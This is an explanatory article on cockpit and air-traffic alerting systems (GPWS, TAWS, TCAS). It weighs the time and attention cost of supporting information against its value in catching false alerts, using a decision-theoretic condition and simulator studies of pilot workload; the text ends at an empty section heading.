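# The attention cost of supporting information in time-critical automated alerts

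## What an automated alert tells the operator and what it leaves out

A time-critical alert warns of harm that people can avoid only by acting within seconds. Aircraft, industrial plants and cars give such alerts. Some alerts consist only of a command ("pull up"). Others add supporting information, which is anything shown beyond the alert itself, such as its input data, threshold, reasoning, confidence level or a forecast. Supporting information can help an operator understand the situation and catch a wrong alert. It also has an attention cost, which is the time and mental effort it takes away from responding and from other tasks. Aviation has dealt with both the benefits and the attention cost since the 1970s, when airliners began to carry ground-proximity warning equipment.

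An airliner is descending through cloud towards an airport among hills, and the pilots can see nothing through the windscreen. Red lights come on and a recorded voice calls "Terrain, terrain, pull up", then keeps repeating "pull up". Honeywell's *Mark V and Mark VII EGPWS Pilot's Guide* (2011), which covers the company's own equipment, lists the response as full thrust, autopilot off, and a smooth but aggressive pitch-up towards the point where the stall warning begins, followed by a climb until the warning stops and the aircraft is safe. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, advises crews flying at night or in cloud, "Do not delay reaction for diagnosis."

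Designers must decide what else, if anything, those two pilots should see at that moment, such as a map of the hills, the distance to the ridge or the rule that set off the alarm.

### How an alert comes about

Operators need alerts because they are busy and don't watch for rare dangers reliably. Colcombe explains in a dissertation on alarm systems that automated monitoring frees the operator's time, and often their eyes, for other work. The alert then has to draw their attention back. US requirements and guidance compiled for cockpit designers (Department of Transportation, 2013) call for cautions and warnings to reach the crew through at least two senses, and for warnings to enable the crew to take corrective action.

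Before the pilot hears an alert, sensors measure something about the aircraft, and a computer projects those measurements forward, in some systems using a stored map. If the projection crosses a threshold, the computer issues a spoken caution or command.

The ground proximity warning system (GPWS) of the 1970s is a simple example. Engineers built it to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which an airworthy aircraft under its pilots' control flies into ground, water or an obstacle, usually because the crew do not know how close it is. Before GPWS, large passenger aircraft had about 3.5 such fatal accidents a year. In 1974 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required large turbine-powered airliners to carry GPWS.

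GPWS relies on a radio altimeter, which measures the height above the ground directly beneath the aircraft. In the mode that guards against excessive descent, the computer checks that height and the rate of descent against two boundaries. When the aircraft crosses the outer boundary, amber caution lights come on and a voice calls "Sinkrate, sinkrate", repeating the call each time the height falls by another 20 percent. When it crosses the inner boundary, the warning lights come on and the voice repeats "Pull up" continuously. Another mode tracks how fast the measured height is decreasing, so it detects ground rising under an aircraft in level flight. Honeywell retains both modes in its later equipment.

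A radio altimeter measures height above the ground directly below the aircraft, so it does not detect a steep slope ahead until the aircraft is nearly over it. When an American Airlines Boeing 757 flew into a mountain in Colombia in 1995, its GPWS gave the warning 13 seconds before the crash. The early systems also gave no warning if the aircraft came down short of the runway with wheels and flaps set for landing, because they could not distinguish this from an ordinary landing.

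The successor is generically called a terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS); Honeywell's version, the enhanced GPWS or EGPWS, appeared in 1996. It keeps the old modes and adds the aircraft's position, taken from satellite navigation or the flight computer, and worldwide databases of terrain and runways. It also has a less complete database of tall man-made obstacles in certain regions. The computer projects two "ribbons" along the flight path, one for cautions and one for warnings. Each starts a quarter of a nautical mile wide and spreads by three degrees to either side, more in a turn. Their length depends on speed and on the distance to the nearest runway. When terrain in the database enters the caution ribbon, typically 60 seconds before the projected collision, the crew hear "Caution terrain", repeated every seven seconds while the conflict lasts. When terrain enters the warning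 ribbon, typically 30 seconds before the projected collision, they hear "Terrain, terrain, pull up". At 240 knots, those times equal distances of four and two nautical miles. The FAA (2000), in the rule that made TAWS compulsory on most turbine-powered aircraft, argued that the earlier warning and the forward view give crews more time.

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) applies the same chain to other aircraft. It interrogates their transponders, extrapolates their range and height, and alerts the pilots to a threatening aircraft about 40 seconds before a possible collision. At about 25 seconds it commands a climb or descent, which pilots do not always follow, and coordinates with the other aircraft's equipment so that the two commands are opposite.

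### Commands, pictures and the time budget

A command display gives the operator an action to carry out, such as "Pull up," while a status display shows the situation and leaves the choice of action to the operator. This distinction is an old one in the design of cockpit aids. *Compatibility and Consistency in Display-Control Systems* (1992) treated command and status as two levels of decision support.

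TAWS contains both a command and supporting information. Its terrain display shows the ground around and ahead of the aircraft, coloured by relative height. In Honeywell's scheme, dense red marks ground more than 2,000 feet above the aircraft, yellow marks ground from somewhat below it to 2,000 feet above, and green marks ground lower still. Terrain that triggers a caution turns solid yellow, and terrain that triggers a warning turns solid red. In some installations the display appears automatically when the alert sounds, with the range reset to about ten nautical miles. The designers of those cockpits have therefore chosen to show a crew in cloud a map of the reason for the command as well as giving the command itself.

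How the crew should use the map is less settled. Honeywell's guide says that after a caution, pilots should stop any descent, climb as necessary, and analyse all available instruments and information to find the best course. After a warning, it recommends only climbing, unless the crew are in visual conditions or judge from everything available that turning while climbing is safer. It also says that the terrain picture is not accurate enough to be the sole basis for avoiding terrain. IATA, however, advises against diagnosis at night or in cloud after cautions as well as warnings. In recorded alerts reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, pilots responded to "terrain, terrain" at much the same rate as to "terrain, pull up", so crews may distinguish less between cautions and warnings in practice than either text implies.

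How much analysis a crew can afford depends on the time budget, the time between the alert and the last moment at which the right action still works. It is shorter than the time to impact, because an escape manoeuvre needs time to take effect:

time budget = time from alert to impact − time the manoeuvre needs

Suppose a warning comes 30 seconds before an aircraft would hit a ridge, and the aircraft needs 18 seconds to climb clear once its nose comes up. (The 18 seconds is an invented figure; the true one varies with speed, weight and slope.) The pilot then has 12 seconds to hear the voice warning, understand it, read whatever is on the screen and move the controls. If the warning comes 13 seconds before impact, there is already too little time to climb clear, and no display can help. A caution that comes 60 seconds before impact leaves the pilot 42 seconds.

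*Integrating Critical Information on Flight Deck Displays* (Ververs, Dorneich and colleagues, 2002), which reports an experiment at Honeywell's laboratories, uses a finer scale. It classes a condition as time-critical if the crew must respond within 60 seconds, tactical if the threat is one to ten minutes away, and strategic beyond that, with some adjustment for certainty. When the crew has only 12 seconds to respond, looking at a picture of the hills would take most of that time. Ten minutes out, the crew can easily spare those seconds, and the picture may keep the aircraft away from the ridge altogether.

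According to Peryer and Noyes (2005), a pilot must recognise an auditory alert, analyse its meaning against other information on the flight deck, and then resolve the unsafe condition. Supporting information helps with the analysis. A command display lets the crew go almost straight from recognising the alert to using the controls, because the computer has already done the analysis.

Arguments about which is better often use two terms from psychology. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Workload is the mental demand of a task. Researchers ask operators to rate their workload or infer it from how well they perform a second task at the same time. A display can change situation awareness without changing workload, and vice versa. Designers add supporting information mainly to raise situation awareness, while critics worry mainly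 about workload.

### Reading time, diverted attention and reopened decisions

People who say that extra information "slows the pilot down" may mean any of several things, and the remedies differ.

Most obviously, supporting information takes time to read. The operator has to find the display and understand it before acting, and how long this takes depends on the display's form as well as its size. Coury and Boulette (1992) trained twenty people to identify the state of a system from either digits or a polygon whose shape changed with the readings, then limited them to 100, 50 and 25 percent of their own average unhurried time. How people responded under these limits depended on the type of display and on how uncertain the system's state was. So a designer can make a given fact quicker to read without removing it.

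Diverted attention can harm other tasks even when a pilot responds to the alert in time. The pilot may let the airspeed drop or miss a radio call because he or she is looking at the screen. This effect would show up only in measures of the other tasks or of workload, not in the response time to the alert.

Supporting information can also reopen a decision the computer has already made. In a terrain alert, the computer has compared the flight path with the terrain and chosen a climb. A pilot who is also shown the terrain can repeat the comparison and may reach a different answer. This can happen after a single glance at a clear picture, so shortening or simplifying the display does not prevent it. Pritchett (1998), in *Pilot Situation Awareness and Alerting System Commands*, drew on three experiments and concluded that cockpits lose the expected safety gains when situation displays and alert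 commands appear to conflict. They can appear to conflict even when both are correct. For example, a map of the ground now and a command based on the flight path 30 seconds ahead can look contradictory to a pilot who has to choose between them at once.

An experiment by Ververs and colleagues shows that the same display can slow pilots' response to an alert and still lower their workload. Twelve professional pilots flew twelve simulated scenarios. In some runs they could overlay terrain, traffic, weather and route on one display; in others they could call up only one layer at a time. With the overlaid display, pilots took longer to press the button that silences the master caution and warning light (7.78 seconds against 6.49), but they made fewer button presses over the scenario (12.2 against 17.6) and rated their workload lower (3.9 against 4.9 on the standard NASA-TLX questionnaire). Measuring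 only response time or only workload would therefore have missed part of the overlay's effect.

Pilots took 1.3 seconds longer to silence the light when the display overlaid the information than when they pressed keys to change layers. The researchers suggest that pilots looked at the overlaid picture before they turned to the light, so they may have spent the extra time reading. They also note that the silencing button was beside the layer keys, so part of the gap may be because pilots who were changing layers already had a hand near it. The arrangement of the display had no consistent effect on how long pilots took to resolve the conflict with the terrain, which is a different task from silencing the light. Both conditions provided the same information, so the result concerns layout more than quantity.

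Misleading information does harm through its content, however little attention it takes to read. A crew may read a wrong map quickly and still fly the wrong way. The FAA's certification rules in *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS)* (2017) rate a computer malfunction that produces false warnings, misleading information or an unannounced loss of function as a major failure in the two higher classes of equipment, but rate simple loss of the function as minor. A display can also mislead when it is working correctly. Honeywell's terrain picture leaves out hills beyond the range the pilot has selected and shows ground far below the aircraft as black, so an empty screen means only that nothing within that range is high enough to draw.

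Experiments on extra information need to separate this possibility from the attention costs, or the effects of inaccurate information will be mistaken for those of distraction. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) did so by deliberately varying accuracy. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew simulated approaches into icing with a status display, a command display or no aid. Accurate advice from either display improved how they handled the ice. Inaccurate information made them perform worse than pilots who had no aid, and the loss was particularly large with command displays, since a bare command can be followed just as quickly when it is wrong.

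### The case for showing the reasons

The strongest argument for showing the reasons behind an alert is that without them, an operator cannot tell a wrong alert from a right one, because both produce the same voice and red light.

TAWS can give false alerts, when there is no hazard. Honeywell instructs crews to switch off the look-ahead functions manually within 15 nautical miles of an airport missing from the runway database, to prevent unwanted alerts. The alert thresholds also change in ways that a pilot would struggle to reconstruct. The outer boundary for excessive descent shifts when the aircraft is above the radio beam that guides it to the runway. The database also changes the boundaries at certain airports where ordinary approaches used to set off nuisance alerts. One of the modes can switch to a less sensitive envelope depending on flap setting or, in later versions, distance from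 the destination. These adjustments make false alerts rarer, but they also make the alert logic harder to infer from the instrument panel.

Ververs and colleagues complain that pilots can no longer easily interpret alerts from newer systems in general or check their credibility, because complex algorithms trigger the alerts from many parameters that the pilot often cannot readily see. They link this problem to misplaced trust, relying on automation too much or too little, and the awkward position of a captain who remains responsible for the aircraft while an automated system generates the commands.

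An alert can include a brief reason. In one simulator study, the time-critical voice alerts included both the source of the threat and the escape maneuver ("terrain", then "pull up"), and pilots let these messages play longer than others before silencing them. The researchers took this as a sign that the added words were useful, but acknowledged that the pilots may simply have been too busy to turn the sound off.

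Training does not remove the difficulty. *Reviewing The Role of Cockpit Alerting Systems* (Pritchett, 2001) discusses how to train pilots to accept false alarms and the conflicting messages they often receive about how to use alerting systems. The crew in cloud may have been told both to obey at once and to remember that the system can be wrong. Without supporting information, they can judge whether the alert is wrong only from what they knew before it sounded, or by using some of their limited response time to look for evidence elsewhere in the cockpit.

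## When checking an alert is worth the time it takes

A crew that can check a ground warning will sometimes avoid an unnecessary climb and will sometimes climb too late. Which matters more depends on how often warnings are wrong, how much harm each mistake does and how long the check takes. Horvitz and Barry (2013), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, describe a general way to weigh these factors, which they developed in the 1990s for NASA engineers monitoring the Space Shuttle's engines from the ground. If an engine had a fault during a burn, an engineer had to decide whether to continue, halt the burn or redirect the fuel. Continuing could destroy the Shuttle, and halting too early could force it to ditch in the ocean.

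In decision theory, free information can only improve a person's choices. A computer can easily display data it already holds, but people need time to read the data and may find it confusing. Horvitz and Barry therefore define the net value of a piece of information as the expected result of deciding with it, including the effect of the delay, minus the expected result of deciding without it. Information that doesn't change the decision has no benefit, and it does harm when the delay in reading it makes the result worse.

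### A condition for adding information

For an alert with a single command, the comparison needs eight quantities:

- L is the time budget.
- R is the operator's response time to a bare alert, which varies from one occasion to the next.
- c is the time that the supporting information adds.
- p is the share of alerts that are false.
- q is the chance that the information exposes a false alert, so that the operator does not obey it.
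- e is the chance that the information makes the operator reject a valid alert.
- G is the loss from obeying a false alert, such as an unnecessary climb.
- H is the loss from failing to act on a valid one, such as a crash.

Suppose an operator who gets a bare alert always obeys it. False alerts then cost G each, and valid alerts cost H whenever the operator is too late. Writing P for probability, the expected loss per alert is

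p·G + (1−p)·H·P(R > L)

With supporting information, the operator obeys fewer false alerts but responds c seconds later and sometimes rejects a valid alert. The expected loss becomes approximately

p·(1−q)·G + (1−p)·H·[P(R + c > L) + e]

This is approximate because it counts some failures twice: an operator who wrongly rejects an alert might have been too late anyway. The overlap is tiny when e is small. The information is worth adding if it lowers the expected loss, which means

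p·q·G > (1−p)·H·[P(R + c > L) − P(R > L) + e]

The left side is the saving from false alerts that the operator no longer obeys. On the right, the difference between the two probabilities is the share of valid alerts that the operator would have acted on in time with a bare alert but acts on too late with the information. This happens only when the operator had less than c seconds to spare. The remaining term, e, covers cases where the operator believes a wrong picture, misreads a correct one or thinks the picture contradicts the command.

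Some invented figures show how much the time budget matters. Suppose response times to the bare alert are normally distributed with a mean of 5 seconds, which is also the response time assumed in TCAS, and a standard deviation of 2 seconds. Reading the information adds 2 seconds. Half of all alerts are false, and the information lets operators identify 80 percent of those. Obeying a false alert does 1 unit of harm, and failing to act on a valid one does 1,000. The information also leads operators to reject 5 valid alerts in 10,000. The benefit of identifying false alerts is 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4 units per alert, whatever the time budget.

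| Time budget | Late with a bare alert | Late with information | Cost per alert | Benefit per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.6% | 6.7% | 30.5 | 0.4 |
| 12 s | 0.02% | 0.6% | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 14 s | under 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.36 | 0.4 |
| 30 s | negligible | negligible | 0.25 | 0.4 |

With 10 seconds available, the two seconds of reading do about 75 times as much harm as good. With 30 seconds, almost nobody is late, and the only remaining harm comes from wrongful rejections. Reading becomes worthwhile at just under 14 seconds. In the earlier ridge example, the pilot had 12 seconds after the warning and 42 seconds after the caution, so on these figures a map would be worth reading only after the caution. Real response times usually include more very slow responses than a normal distribution does, which would probably raise this threshold.

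At 30 seconds, the result depends heavily on e. If the information made operators reject more than 8 valid alerts in 10,000, it would do net harm however much time they had. A simulator study with a dozen pilots cannot detect a rate that low. To show with 95 percent confidence that e is below 0.0008, an experimenter would need about 3,750 valid alerts with no wrongful rejections. A two-second delay is much easier to measure, so designers can learn more about c than about e from experiments.

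### Why so many alerts are false

Whether supporting information is worth the time it takes also depends on the share of alerts that are false. With a time budget of 30 seconds and the other figures unchanged, it is worth the time once about 38 percent of alerts are false. With 10 seconds, nearly 99 percent would have to be false.

Such high rates do occur, because hazards are rare. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, point out that even a sensitive alarm with a low false alarm rate can be wrong most of the times it sounds. In another invented example, one encounter in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 99 percent of dangerous encounters and wrongly reacts to 1 percent of safe ones. In a million encounters it gives 99 valid alerts and 9,999 false ones, so 99 percent of its alerts are false. Suppose the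 designer raises the threshold, and the detector now reacts to only 0.1 percent of safe encounters but catches only 90 percent of dangerous ones. About 92 percent of alerts are still false, and the detector misses ten hazards instead of one. Designers usually consider a missed hazard much worse than a false alert, so they set thresholds low.

They also set thresholds low to give people more time. Jones explains in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that an earlier collision warning gives a driver more time and distance to respond but is more likely to be unnecessary, because the sensors may be wrong or the danger may pass. Operators therefore tend to have the most time to check the alerts that most need checking, and little time to check last-moment alerts, which are more likely to be right.

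Most of the field figures come from air traffic control, where software warns controllers that two aircraft may come too close or that one is too low. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated the share of nuisance alerts from how long alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded. Their estimates for aircraft en route were 62 percent of conflict alerts and 91 percent of low-altitude warnings. Around airports, they were 44 and 61 percent. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined the radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts and classed 47 percent as false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts from a West African control system over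 11 months to be false.

These studies did not all count the same thing. A nuisance alert may be correct by its own rule and still be useless, for instance when the controller has already dealt with the aircraft. Operators may not distinguish nuisance alerts from false alarms either. Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2020), in *ATC Signaling Systems*, give the example of a smoke detector set off by burning toast. The detector has worked properly, but people call the alert a false alarm because there is no fire.

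People who get many false alerts may respond more slowly or stop responding, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Some turn the alarm off. Ruskin and colleagues cite the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where the crew worked for a year before the disaster with a combustible-gas alarm inhibited so that false alarms would not disturb them at night.

However, the effect does not always appear. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers made no response to most alerts. This could reflect mistrust, but many of those alerts were very brief, and a controller may also have solved the problem already. When Wickens and colleagues compared facilities, those with more false alerts did not have more missed or delayed responses to valid ones, and controllers often acted before the alert sounded. Ruskin and colleagues attribute this to controllers' professionalism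 and constant engagement with the task. Controllers also watch the traffic continuously, so they may do much of the checking before an alert arrives, when it does not delay their response.

### Experiments with imperfect traffic alerts

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, tested the effect of lowering the alert threshold in two experiments with twelve student pilots each. As a stand-in for flying, the pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a rectangle while they watched a traffic display in the corner of the same screen. A new aircraft appeared on the display every ten seconds, 80 in each 14-minute run. About half would come within three nautical miles, and the pilots had to click on those, with the left or right mouse button to choose which way to send the aircraft.

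An alert that was right about three-quarters of the time helped participants. It made 10 false alerts and 10 misses per run in the experiment with a neutral threshold, and 16 false alerts and 4 misses per run in the one with a low threshold.

Pilots did better with the low threshold. Their d′, which measures how well they told conflicts from safe passes (zero means guessing), was 3.38, compared with 1.89 with the neutral threshold. Their tracking error was about 11 percent lower (244.7 compared with 273.7). Average response times, 8.86 and 9.49 seconds, did not differ reliably overall, but the low threshold slowed pilots by about a second when the tracking task was easy. This slowing is a mild cry-wolf effect, and it did not reduce the pilots' accuracy.

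The researchers' explanation is that when an alert rarely misses anything, pilots can trust its silence and give more attention to flying. This is supported by the finding that, when the alert could only sound or stay silent, pilots with the low threshold took 1.3 seconds longer to notice the conflicts it missed. But Colcombe, who also recorded eye movements, found no difference between the experiments in how pilots divided their gaze between the two tasks. Wickens and Colcombe say the large gain in accuracy remains partly unexplained. The alert had become only slightly more accurate, and a different group of pilots used each threshold.

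The experiments also covered only fairly low rates of false alerts. About 22 percent of alerts were false with the neutral threshold and 30 percent with the low one, well below most of the rates from air traffic control. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending the result to systems in which most alerts are false. Conflicts were far more common in the experiments than in real airspace, and the tracking task probably required more looking than real flying does.

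In half of the runs, the alert had a middle level, shown in amber or spoken as "traffic traffic", for aircraft that would pass at three or four miles, where conflicts were hardest to judge. The researchers expected this very small piece of supporting information to help pilots decide when to leave the tracking task, but it did not. With the neutral threshold, tracking error was higher with the three-level alert (282.25) than with the two-level one (264.5). With the low threshold, the extra level made pilots less accurate when tracking was difficult.

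The three-level alert could also slow pilots down. With the low threshold, they took 12.91 seconds to respond to conflicts that triggered the middle level, compared with 9.80 seconds for the same conflicts under the two-level alert. Colcombe ran two further experiments in which mental arithmetic with headings, altitudes and airspeeds replaced the joystick task. In these, the three-level alert added an average of 1.1 seconds when pilots heard the numbers and 1.4 seconds when they read them. It improved accuracy only when both the alerts and the numbers were spoken.

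If one extra colour or phrase can add more than a second, the 2 seconds in the invented example is not an unreasonably high value for c. Some of the delay may have been deliberate, since amber signals less urgency and a conflict is easier to judge as the aircraft gets closer. Colcombe timed responses from the moment an aircraft appeared, not from the alert, so her averages cannot be used as values of R. All the pilots could see the traffic throughout, so her results don't show how much time the traffic picture itself adds or saves. Colcombe suggests that a graded alert could be much more useful to an operator who cannot see the underlying data.

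### What the condition leaves out

The condition assumes that the operator can only obey or refuse, but information can also lead to a better action than the one commanded. Horvitz and Barry allow for alternatives, such as redirecting fuel instead of halting the burn, by comparing the best of all available actions with and without the information. A view of the valley might show an aircrew that turning while climbing will save them when a straight climb will not. This added benefit could be large because it would be measured in units of H.

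The condition also treats each alert separately, although operators learn from one to the next. An operator who has obeyed twenty false alerts may hesitate at the next alert or look for evidence before acting. The bare alert is then slower than R implies, and the harm from each false alert exceeds G. Information that explains false alerts might preserve the operator's trust. It might also give operators practice in rejecting alerts, which could raise e. The calculation starts only when an alert sounds, so it leaves out hazards that the alert logic misses but a status display may show.

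The delay c is not fixed either. Horvitz and Barry note that it may depend on how unsure people are about the best action and how critical the situation seems to them. A pilot who sees that time is short may not look at the map at all. Some cues make c negative by shortening the response, for example by directing the operator's eyes to the threat. Such a cue is worth adding even if it never exposes a false alert, as long as the late responses it prevents outnumber the wrongful rejections it causes.

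## What extra information does to attention and workload

Supporting information can shorten or lengthen a response, depending largely on what the operator has to do with it. Finding it, reading it and relating it to the alert all use vision and memory, and people can do only a little of this at once.

### Limits of sight and memory

People see fine detail only close to the point they are looking at, so a pilot who is reading one screen cannot read anything else. In *Predictive Features of a Cockpit Traffic Display*, Wickens and Morphew (1997) measured how well pilots monitored the view outside while using a traffic display to avoid another aircraft. A strip along the top of the screen represented the view through the windscreen. Faint ellipses appeared in the strip, and pilots could detect one only by looking straight at it. Pilots missed about 30 percent of the ellipses, although each stayed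 up for 15 seconds, and took about 4.1 seconds on average to respond.

Working memory holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment. Svensson, Angelborg-Thanderz and Wilson (1999), in *Models of Pilot Performance for Systems and Mission Evaluation*, cite the psychologist George Miller's finding that people can handle only about half a dozen items in it. Extra information sometimes reduces the load on working memory. Helleberg and Wickens point out that a pilot has to remember a spoken message from air traffic control, but a text message stays on the screen, so the pilot can finish a demanding task before responding.

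Operators' memory is strained most when they have to combine items. To judge which of two aircraft will arrive first, a pilot must divide each one's distance by its speed and compare the answers. Pankok and Kaber (2014), in *Cockpit displays of traffic information and pilot bias in time-to-contact judgments*, describe division as the hardest of the four basic operations to do mentally. Pilots tend to avoid the division by relying mainly on distance, which gives the wrong answer when the farther aircraft is much faster.

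Extra information clutters a display and can slow a search even for people who never read it. If an operator looks for one symbol among n by checking them one by one in random order, at 0.2 seconds each (an invented figure), the search takes 0.2 × (n + 1)/2 seconds on average. That is 1.3 seconds with 12 symbols and 2.5 seconds with 24. Confirming that a symbol is absent takes longer, 2.4 and 4.8 seconds, because the operator has to check them all. Operators can usually skip this search if the symbol flashes or has its own colour, because the eye goes almost straight to it. This advantage shrinks on displays that already use a lot of colour, such as a terrain display with a coloured background.

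Operators have less attention for supporting information in an emergency. According to the National Research Council's *Tactical Display for Soldiers* (1997), people under stress use some of their mental resources to cope with the stress itself. They often maintain their performance by attending only to the cues they need and filtering out the rest. An operator may therefore filter out the supporting information, in which case it takes almost no time but doesn't help.

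### What each measure misses

Besides workload ratings and second tasks, researchers record where people look and how their bodies react. All these measures of attention are indirect, and they often give conflicting results.

Gaze records show where people look, but not what they take in or how much attention they give to a spoken explanation. The share of looks that go to a display can also mislead, because it depends on how long the task lasts. If a cue lets a pilot answer after two glances, both at the traffic display, that display's share is 100 percent even though it took hardly any time. Pankok and Kaber suspect that something like this affected their figures.

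A second task measures only the kind of demand that competes with it. The faint ellipses measure time spent looking at the display, but a pilot could be doing hard sums while looking at the strip and still notice them. Blink rate can also miss some kinds of demand. People generally blink less when a task needs close visual attention, but *Blink counts can differentiate between task type and load* (2017) cites an experiment in which blink rate fell as a tracking task became harder but not as mental arithmetic did.

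Extra information can increase workload without affecting performance on the main task. Svensson and colleagues explain that pilots compensate for higher demands, so their flying gets worse mainly when the demands exceed their capacity. Workload ratings can detect the extra effort before that point. On the NASA-TLX, for instance, people rate mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration. However, people cannot observe all their own mental processes, and they forget. They rate workload higher when asked close to its peak, so one rating for a half-hour flight could easily miss ten seconds of overload around an alert.

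People's ratings of their own situation awareness need even more caution, because they may not know what they have missed. When Svensson's group tested an awareness scale at a Swedish commercial flight school, the pilots' self-ratings had little relation to their instructors' ratings of them.

Heart rate changes from moment to moment, so researchers can compare it with changes on the screen. But movement and breathing also affect it, and it sometimes does not reflect workload differences that appear in ratings.

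### Fighter pilots with more on the screen

Svensson and colleagues found direct signs of an attention cost in a simulator study published in 1997 and summarised in their 1999 report. Swedish fighter pilots flew low and fast while the number of objects on a cockpit tactical display varied. With more objects, the pilots took longer looks down at the display and shorter looks up at the outside world. Looks down lasting at least four seconds were more frequent when pilots rated their workload higher (a correlation of 0.51). An aircraft flying at 450 knots covers more than 900 metres in four seconds.

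Even moderately complex information also made the pilots fly worse. They flew higher, held their altitude less steadily and corrected altitude errors later. The effect was strongest 20 to 40 seconds after a change in the information load. If that delay applies elsewhere, a display that was crowded half a minute ago could still be affecting a pilot when an alert sounds.

However, the study does not isolate the effect of the display, because the number of objects shown depended on the tactical situation. A fuller screen also meant that more was happening. Pilots would still need to think about a hostile aircraft if the display did not show it. The group's later study of 144 real missions has the same limitation. Pilots' rated workload rose almost linearly across five levels of mission complexity, but complex missions differ from simple ones in much more than the amount of information on a screen.

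The pilots in the 1997 study who flew better also tended to handle the tactical information better (a correlation of 0.59), so flying and reading the display did not simply trade off against each other. Among pilots who performed above average, heart rate followed the number of objects on the display, so even the physical signs of load depended partly on skill.

### Forecasts of system faults

In *Pilot Mental Workload with Predictive System Status Information*, Trujillo (1998) came closer to isolating the effect of the information by giving different groups of pilots different messages about the same faults. Twelve airline pilots acted as captain on simulated flights from Washington to Paris while a colleague flew the aircraft. Each dealt with four faults, including a loss of cabin pressure and an overheating cargo hold. One group saw only the usual alert, such as "CABIN ALT" for cabin altitude.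 Another also saw an earlier message that the reading was rising or falling abnormally. The third saw a countdown to the alert, such as "CABIN ALT 7MIN". The alert was due one, five or fifteen minutes after the fault began, or not until after landing.

Pilots rated their workload, on average, at 28 out of 100 with no forecast, 43 with the direction of change and 40 with the countdown. Only the difference between 28 and 43 was statistically significant. Pilots with either forecast also rated their awareness of the aircraft's systems lower than pilots with no forecast did.

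There are reasons to doubt that these results show extra information simply made things worse for the pilots. Each group had only four pilots. Those without a forecast may have given favourable ratings partly because they did not yet know that anything was wrong. Trujillo suggests that a lower awareness rating could mean that the pilot had recognised a problem and saw the need to spend more effort on it. In an earlier paper she had found that pilots with forecasts opened checklists, descended, diverted and declared emergencies sooner, so the higher workload may have come from starting work earlier.

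The ratings only partly support Trujillo's statement, in her summary, that awareness improved with more time before the alert. On a scale of 1 to 5, they averaged 4.88 with one minute's notice, 4.73 with five, 4.77 with fifteen and 4.84 when the alert would come after landing. The drop between one minute and five was the only reliable difference, and the rise after that was slight. Trujillo's explanation for the drop is that pilots with one minute treated the fault as they would an ordinary alert and followed the checklist, while those with five minutes began to diagnose it.

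She attributes most of the extra workload to deciding what to do. Airlines gave pilots procedures for an alert but none for a reading that was still approaching the alert level. A later experiment, in which participants did have a procedure to follow, fits this explanation. In *Predictive Information*, Trujillo, Bruneau and Press asked six private pilots and six non-pilots to keep a moving target centred with a joystick, watch for system faults and correct them using a checklist. With a countdown to the alert, participants noticed faults after 33 seconds instead of 64 and started the checklist about 30 seconds earlier. In a questionnaire, they rated the workload of finding the faulty component about 53 percent lower with the countdown.

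The later experiment included the checklist that Trujillo thought the earlier one lacked, but the two also differ in other ways. Keeping a target centred is simpler than managing a flight over the Atlantic, and the questionnaire asked about finding the fault rather than the whole job. A direct test would give pilots the same countdown on the same flight, with and without a procedure.

### Predicting another aircraft's path

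Pilots can also use a forecast of another aircraft's path, but the evidence that this has a general attention cost is weaker. In Wickens and Morphew's experiment, 15 flight instructors (the abstract gives 18) flew 60 scenarios of one to two minutes each. In most scenarios, one other aircraft was on course to pass within three miles horizontally and 1,500 feet vertically. The pilots had to avoid it while straying as little as possible from their set speed, height and heading.

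All three versions of the display showed where the pilot's own aircraft would be over the next 45 seconds. The first showed only the current position of the other aircraft, so pilots had to extend its path in their heads. The second drew that path. The third also added a "threat vector", a line from the pilot's own predicted path to the point where the other aircraft would pass closest. If the tip of the line touched the other aircraft's predicted path, the two were heading for a conflict. The line moved closer to the pilot's own symbol as the time to the closest pass decreased.

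Each addition reduced the number of predicted conflicts, meaning those that would occur if both aircraft carried on as they were. Actual conflicts and overall workload ratings also fell with each addition, but neither trend was statistically significant (p = 0.09 and p = 0.08). Mental demand ratings fell clearly. Wickens and Morphew cite earlier research in which predictive displays improved control but raised workload, and suggest that careful design may have prevented that increase here.

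The time pilots took to notice the faint ellipses did not differ reliably between the displays. The additions therefore seem to have reduced how much pilots had to think without making them look at the display for longer, though a small difference might not show up with only 15 pilots. Nor did the additions free any time for looking outside. Clutter had little chance to do harm because the screen never showed more than one other aircraft, and showing twenty, each with a predictor line, would be a much harder test.

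The threat vector affected pilots' workload and also led them to turn more and fly longer routes than they did with the predictor lines alone. Wickens and Morphew think the extra steering, or the effort of reading the vector, cancelled part of the workload saving.

The predictions in that experiment were always based on correct information. Wickens, Gempler and Morphew (2000), in *Workload and Reliability of Predictor Displays in Aircraft Traffic Avoidance*, also tested a predictor that was occasionally wrong. The errors made pilots perform somewhat worse, especially in the more complex conflicts. The researchers take this as evidence that pilots were giving much of their attention to the predictor and less to the aircraft's actual state. But the pilots knew how unreliable the predictor was, and they seem to have divided their attention fairly sensibly between the two.

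A pilot who lets the display work out a path has no independent answer to check it against, so the feature that lowers workload also makes errors harder to catch. Knowing the display's error rate may not be enough protection in a busier cockpit. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, reports that complacency about automation occurs when manual tasks compete with it for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it.

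### A cue compared with a number

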